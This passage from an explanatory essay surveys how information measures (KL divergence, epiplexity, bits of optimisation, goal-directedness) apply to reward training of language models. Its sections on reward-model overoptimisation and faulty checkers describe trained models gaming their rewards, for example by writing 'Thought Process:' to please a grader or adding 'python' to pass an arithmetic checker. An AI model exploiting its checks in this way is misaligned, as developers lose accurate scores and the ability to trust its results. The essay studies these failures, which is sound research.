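The best-known evidence for expansion comes from ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reward training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty comes to dominate. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point. In the idealised example with β = 0.2, selection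 could raise a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 to only about 13%. If the resulting model then becomes the reference, the pass rate can rise to about 96% under the same penalty.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that ProRL's developers argue their training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that this happened on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, while performance on other tasks levelled off.

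NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a closely related project. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in eight successive runs, using about 16,000 hours of processor time. Accuracy on single attempts rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures alone cannot show whether the model gained new abilities or sharpened existing ones. But the puzzles and programming tasks gave credit for partial success, for example based on the share of tests a program passed, and step-by-step selection needs this kind of partial score.

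A fall in pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities either. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that continued training on problems the model can already solve has almost no effect on large-k scores except to lower them. Such losses can hide gains on other problems. The study selected problems that the base model had failed to solve and retested the model on them during training. Some became solvable, including some from a separate benchmark.

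This comparison needs a control for luck. If a model's pass rate on a problem is 1 in 256, all 256 samples will fail 37% of the time, and a second set of 256 from the same unchanged model would then have a 63% chance of including a success. Some "unsolvable" problems will therefore appear to become solvable without any training. The study's other experiment avoids this bias because it compared pass@256 across whole benchmarks. When updates were restricted to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

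Studies disagree about when any expansion of abilities happens. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reward training to a model with a trillion parameters, pass@1,024 rose early and then levelled off while accuracy on single attempts kept improving. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early narrowing followed by a later expansion. The early rise in *Ring-Zero* could partly reflect better formatting, since a base model may fail because the checker cannot read its answers. Differences in the models and their training could also explain the disagreement.

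*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that reward training helps when a model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the model gives the correct answer only rarely. It proposes measuring how many problems the model can no longer solve after training, as well as its final score. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* has the cleanest design for testing claims of new ability. It trains a model on known data in an artificial environment where a program can check every step of the reasoning, which rules out contamination and guessing as explanations for the model's success.

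Current evidence suggests that short reward training on mathematics mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. Prolonged or carefully targeted training probably lets a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but the published gains are modest, except for those that required a teacher.

### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

Board games show that reward training can do more than sharpen abilities a model already has. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. Its neural network began with random weights. At the start, a strong strategy had a probability above zero, but no feasible number of random games would have contained one. Training made strong play reliable, and AlphaZero beat the best existing programs.

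Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models differ from Go programs. A language model chooses among far more possible actions, and it starts from a pretrained model, which makes useful answers easier to find but also keeps the search close to what the model already does. A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, so there are at most about 10^512 possible games of 200 moves, compared with 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. In self-play, the opponent also improves along with the program, so each side wins about half the time. At that win rate, the result of a game can supply the most information, up to one bit.

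AlphaZero's success is puzzling because information theory seems to imply that a child who has just learned the rules of Go knows as much about the game as AlphaZero does. The rules determine the best move in every position, so the best move has zero entropy for anyone who knows them, and computation cannot add to what they already imply. Kolmogorov complexity gives a similar answer, since a short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed could regenerate all of AlphaZero's weights. This agrees with the conservation theorem, and Dembski could say that AlphaZero only draws out information that was already in the rules.

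The child cannot work out what the rules of Go imply. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than the 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimates the observable universe could have performed. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures of information don't count the computation needed to work out these implications.

The computation required also affects Dembski's question about the Easter egg. A guide does not always need to know where the egg is. Someone who wants the two prime factors of a 1,000-digit number can check any guess by multiplying, without already knowing the factors. The number determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense they are not new information, even if nobody has been able to find them. But the check shows only whether a guess is right, not how close it is, so it does not make the search easier.

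### Information for an observer with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero as a motivating case for a measure that includes the cost of computation. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T. For each program P, they add its length to the average surprisal of the data X:

length of P + average of log2(1/P(X))

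The program P* with the smallest total gives the shortest description of the data that an observer with time T can use. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The remaining average surprisal is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it stretches a secret seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, no observer with feasible computing power can distinguish the output from coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is tiny because it contains no pattern that such an observer could learn.

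Other computations produce structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, and each takes eight bits to name. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produced a simple pattern that the models learned at once. They could not learn to predict the output of rule 30. Only rule 54 gave them much to learn, and they kept improving on it because its output contains moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways.

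The amount a model has to learn depends on its computing power. With enough, it could predict rule 54 by applying the rule step by step, which takes only a short program. A weaker model has to learn many facts about the shapes and their collisions. When Finzi and colleagues increased the computation available, the estimated epiplexity first rose, then fell abruptly when running the rule became the better method.

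AlphaZero's case is similar. With unlimited time, a short program could search every possible game and would not need the weights. A player with limited time needs a lot of knowledge about which positions are promising. Self-play can create that knowledge from the rules, even though it adds no Shannon information about the best move. The data processing inequality still holds, but it does not limit how much usable knowledge computation can produce.

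One way to estimate epiplexity is to measure how surprising each token is when it first appears in training, subtract how surprising it is to the finished model, and add up the differences. If the average surprisal falls steadily from 4 bits to 2 bits per token over 1,000 tokens, the total is about 1,000 bits. Random data gives almost nothing because the surprisal never falls, and a simple pattern gives little because it falls at once. This method relies on a heuristic step. A stricter method, based on the KL divergence between a teacher model and a student model, usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

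The theory also guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that some data has an epiplexity that grows at least with the logarithm of its length. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is only about 40. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure is useful. In one experiment, models learned from the same chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity and made the models better at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

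The epiplexity of the graded answers used in reward training, for an observer who already has the base model, would measure how much structure those answers add to what the model already provides. It would bear more directly on the sharpening hypothesis than pass@k does. Finzi and colleagues define this conditional form of epiplexity but do not apply it to reward training.

### New mathematics

When a model solves a problem that no person had solved, it cannot have copied the solution from its training text. AlphaEvolve did this when it found a new method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, which anyone can verify with algebra. The method would be just as correct if AlphaEvolve had found it by luck, so it is new knowledge even if finding it took very many attempts.

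The result does not show how much reward training contributed. In the earlier formula for AlphaEvolve, log2(m/p) measured what all of the model's training contributed, where p and m are the success probabilities of random edits and of the model's independent proposals. If m0 is the probability for the same model before reward training, this term splits in two:

log2(m/p) = log2(m0/p) + log2(m/m0)

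The terms on the right measure the contributions of pretraining and reward training. To separate them, AlphaEvolve's developers would have to generate the same number of independent proposals with the language model as it was before reward training. If the trained model did better, that would not show that reward training had created a new ability, because sharpening would also make a rare good proposal appear sooner.

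## Where do these measures mislead about trained systems?

Developers can calculate how far reward training has moved a model from its base model, but the distance does not show whether its answers improved. The other measures in bits have similar gaps.

### Distance is not achievement

Reward training often relies on a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for something the developer cannot easily measure, such as what people would prefer after careful reading. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how this happens as optimisation increases.

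Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. The smaller models' scores served as the proxy rewards. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the true reward.

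The true reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in natural-logarithm units (nats), the true reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reward training: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy, and larger proxies gave a smaller β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since the divergence is d², the gain would fall to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks. For reward training, the same calculation gives a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

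In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward training needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of reward training grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they compared true reward at equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reward training reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but not for comparing how much different methods optimise.

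A model can move a long way from its base model without improving. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the base model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. A model that always uses the first synonym is 20 bits away from the base model, but its answers are no better. Best-of-n would need about 2.8 million samples per question to move that far.

Even within one method, the divergence does not show what the score measures. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 2.65 bits for any score without ties. If the score is the answer's true quality and is normally distributed, the selected answer is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical answer. If half of the score's variance is independent, normally distributed noise, the selected answer is on average only 1.25 standard deviations better. If the score is unrelated to quality, the selected answer is on average no better.

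Noise of this kind reduces the gain but can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. A KL penalty did not help in their experiments. It had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

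A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reward-training curve also fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, which many developers assumed were hard to game. In one study, the grader was a language model that tended to approve stock openings, and after training 94% of the outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another, the checker for a set of logic problems tested only the final labels, and the scored reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250. Some faulty checks did less damage. Incomplete tests for programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on other problems.

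Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of reward error matters more than its frequency. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions at random, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 76% without the errors. A model cannot learn to trigger random errors. But when a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A checker that accepted such answers only half the time did not have this effect.

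Learning to exploit an error like this one can take very few bits. If the base model already produces the trigger in one answer out of 16, a model that always produces it can be as little as 4 bits from the base model.

### A tiny divergence can hide a huge proxy reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more extreme result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the proxy's error. A reward has a *heavy tail* if the probability of rewards above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some models have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

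The proof constructs such a model. Suppose the base model's average reward is zero, and let q be the probability that its answer scores above some high threshold t. The new model raises the total probability of these high-scoring answers from q to c/t, where c is any positive number, and lowers the total probability of the others to match. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The high-scoring answers then contribute more than c/t × t = c to the average reward, so the average is at least about c.

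The KL divergence from the base model is

(c/t) × log2[(c/t)/q] + (1 − c/t) × log2[(1 − c/t)/(1 − q)]

The second term is negative, because the other answers have become less likely. The first is at most (c/t) × log2(1/q). With a heavy tail, log2(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this bound falls to zero as t rises. The average reward still stays at about c or above, and c can be as large as we like. If q instead fell exponentially with t, log2(1/q) would grow in proportion to t, and the bound would not shrink.

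For example, suppose one answer in t³ scores above t, for every t above 1. Then only one answer in 10^18 scores above a million. A new model that gives such answers one time in 10,000 raises the average reward by about 150, but its divergence from the base model is only 0.0045 bits.

The true value hardly changes, since 9,999 answers in 10,000 come from practically the same distribution as before. If the tails of V are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, then by Mroueh's inequality a divergence of 0.0045 bits can raise the average true value by at most 0.08 standard deviations. The gain of 150 is therefore almost entirely error.

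Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can produce any such distribution of answers, because each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. The result requires a proxy reward with a heavy tail and a finite average, and a true value without a heavy tail. It needs no assumption about how the error and the true value are related. But it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would be more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true value could also rise.

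The construction fails for a pass-or-fail reward because that reward can't exceed 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0045 bits can change the probability of any event by at most about 4 percentage points, and this limit applies to both the pass rate under the proxy and true accuracy. But the limit is little reassurance if a single very bad answer could do great harm, because the same divergence allows one answer in 10,000 to be of a kind that the base model practically never gives.

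The result also reverses if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value. The best distribution under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so V increases as much as it would if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

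Both conditions matter. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only in answers of middling value. An extremely high score then most likely comes from a middling answer with a large error. If we select only answers that score above a threshold and keep raising the threshold, their average true value returns to what it was before selection. The same happens with an independent heavy-tailed error if the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. In both cases, this happens even though the bits of optimisation towards the proxy grow without limit.

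Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two, and the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to a Llama model's answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would take about 19 bits and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, so this doesn't rule out a heavy tail. If reward models do have light tails, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors tend to occur in answers that are actually worse.

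### What can a random reward teach?

When Schneider switched off selection in ev, the information in the binding sites decayed. Grading answers by coin toss is a similar control for reward training. Each grade then has one bit of entropy, the most a pass-or-fail grade can have, but gives no information about whether the answer is correct.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Spurious Rewards*. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the answer's format raised it by 13.8 points.

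If the two effects add up, correctness accounts for 7.7 of the 29.1 points. Calculating bits of optimisation from the accuracy before and after training, and crediting them all to the reward, would greatly overestimate how much the model learned from the reward. The coin tosses contained no information about mathematics, so any mathematical knowledge the model used after training on them must have come from the base model.

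Researchers disagree about how random grades could bring it out. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards would push in both directions and largely cancel out without the limit, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes the update favour habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes program code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of its answers with such code from 65% to over 90%. Llama3 and OLMo2 models, which lack the same useful habits, often gained nothing from such rewards.

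In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping mainly makes the model's answers more predictable, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.

Another explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little benefit or even harm for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and argued that test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that uninformative rewards made such a model worse at predicting the text of the questions but better at predicting the answers, as one would expect if training led it to recall stored answers. Leaked test problems may explain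 much of Qwen's gain, but not every case if Chen and colleagues are right.

The gains may also be partly an artefact of low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results for the same models. They argue that, to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. *Reasoning or Memorization?* likewise finds that the prompt format probably made the Qwen base model look weaker than it was. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

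The gains from wrong answers are even harder to explain, because Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that rewarding wrong answers and failing right ones will make a model worse. Some of the gains may come from "wrong" labels that are right. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that built wrong labels from a model's mistakes and found that 16% were correct. With only wrong labels, the model in that study ended 9 points lower on MATH-500.

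*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. It trained an OLMo-2 model on random tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed greatly, although neither version contained a real problem and both used random rewards. The instruction can evidently bring out useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce. A random-reward run is therefore a sensible control for any claim about how many bits a reward supplied.

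### Can we read a goal off behaviour?

In the cases so far, the developer knew which reward the training used. If we know only what a system does, we can always find some ranking of outcomes that puts the actual outcome first. A useful measure therefore has to rule out goals tailored to the behaviour.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a candidate utility function, they consider a family of imperfect agents, one for each level of success. Each agent acts as randomly as it can while achieving its level. When there is only one decision, such an agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to

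e^(β × expected utility of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more often. The goal-directedness of the observed behaviour is its average log probability under the best-fitting agent minus its average log probability under uniformly random choice.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so does the best-fitting agent. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for random choice. The difference is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

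Because β adjusts to fit the behaviour, doubling all the utilities or adding a hundred to each does not change the score. This solves the units problem that affected several of the utility-based measures of optimisation. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores one bit, just as the worst match to the key carried as much mutual information as the best. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give the score for such behaviour a negative sign.

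The measure avoids tailored goals by limiting what the utility function may depend on. In the mouse's case, it may depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese but not on the mouse's movements. If the utility function could depend freely on the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. This is a serious restriction for trained models, because most rewards are scores for text. An investigator has to find something the text affects, such as whether a customer buys a product, and guess that it is the goal.

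They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal agent's score for the actual reward fell, because more ways of behaving now did well. But when they searched over many possible utility functions, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

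The score also depends on where one observes the system. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first steps lead them into different situations. Calculating the score requires running other agents in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but they don't treat a low score as evidence against it because the investigator may have measured the wrong variables.

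J. Bostock, in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to recover known goals from very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. He trained them to predict mathematical sequences, then used reward training on different tasks. He could identify the task each model had been rewarded on by comparing how strongly the model optimised with its scores on the tasks. This avoids tailored goals because the candidates were a short list of tasks fixed beforehand. The experiment shows that such measures can pick the right goal from a list that contains it, but nobody has such a list for a large model that may have learned a goal its developers did not intend.

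### Bits leave out cost and difficulty

Two systems with the same number of bits can require very different amounts of computation. In Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test, 60,000 answers per question gave a divergence of about 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. The first 1,000 answers had already given about 8.5 bits, so the last 6 bits took 59,000 more answers. A model moved 14.4 bits by reward training would write only one answer per question, although the training would also have required computation.

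Similarly, it takes 400 bits to identify the 50 models that Gan and Isola's RandOpt selects. That figure doesn't include the million graded answers used in the search, or the 50 answers required for each new question.

The number of bits also depends on a model's starting pass rate. Raising the rate from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 counts as about 10 bits, while raising it from 1 in 2 counts as only 1 bit, although both models end up equally good. A better base model therefore tends to gain fewer bits. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model performed better overall but gained less from optimisation.

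Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a task takes more ability. For example, following directions correctly through 100 junctions with two exits each can score 100 bits, while choosing the correct diagnosis from eight possibilities can score only 3.

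The rarity of a behaviour among randomly changed models is also a poor guide to difficulty. In most of their models, Gröger and colleagues found random changes that improved maths scores, but for three of their simple test behaviours they found none in any model. Behaviours of this kind, such as answering in a particular language, have narrower target regions than mathematics but are not harder in any ordinary sense.

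The measures answer different questions, and each has its own baseline.

| Measure | Baseline | Question it answers | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | A stated chance hypothesis | How improbable is this outcome? | Every long random sequence scores highly |
| Specified complexity | A stated chance hypothesis | How improbable is a match to a simply described pattern? | Rejecting one chance hypothesis does not rule out selection |
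| Active information | Blind search | How much more likely is this search to succeed? | Depends on how many tries blind search gets |
| Mutual information | Two unrelated variables | How much does one variable reveal about the other? | The worst match can score as high as the best |
| KL divergence | The base model | How far has the distribution of answers moved? | Counts changes that don't matter, and a tiny value can hide a huge proxy reward |
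| Bits of optimisation | Uniform chance or the base model | How rare is a result at least this good? | Ignores the size of the improvement and the cost of finding it |
| Entropy of the reward | The current pass rate | What is the most that one grade can teach? | A random grade can reach the maximum and teach nothing about the task |
| Description length of an update | The base model and an agreed code | How few bits can store the change? | Does not show how many bits the reward supplied |
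| Local volume | Random initial weights | How rare are networks that behave like this one? | Depends on the scale of the initial weights, and estimates probably overstate the bits |
| Epiplexity | An observer with limited computing time | How much structure can the observer learn from the data? | The structure may be useless for the task |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | Uniformly random actions | How well does a goal predict behaviour? | Depends on which variables the goal may involve |
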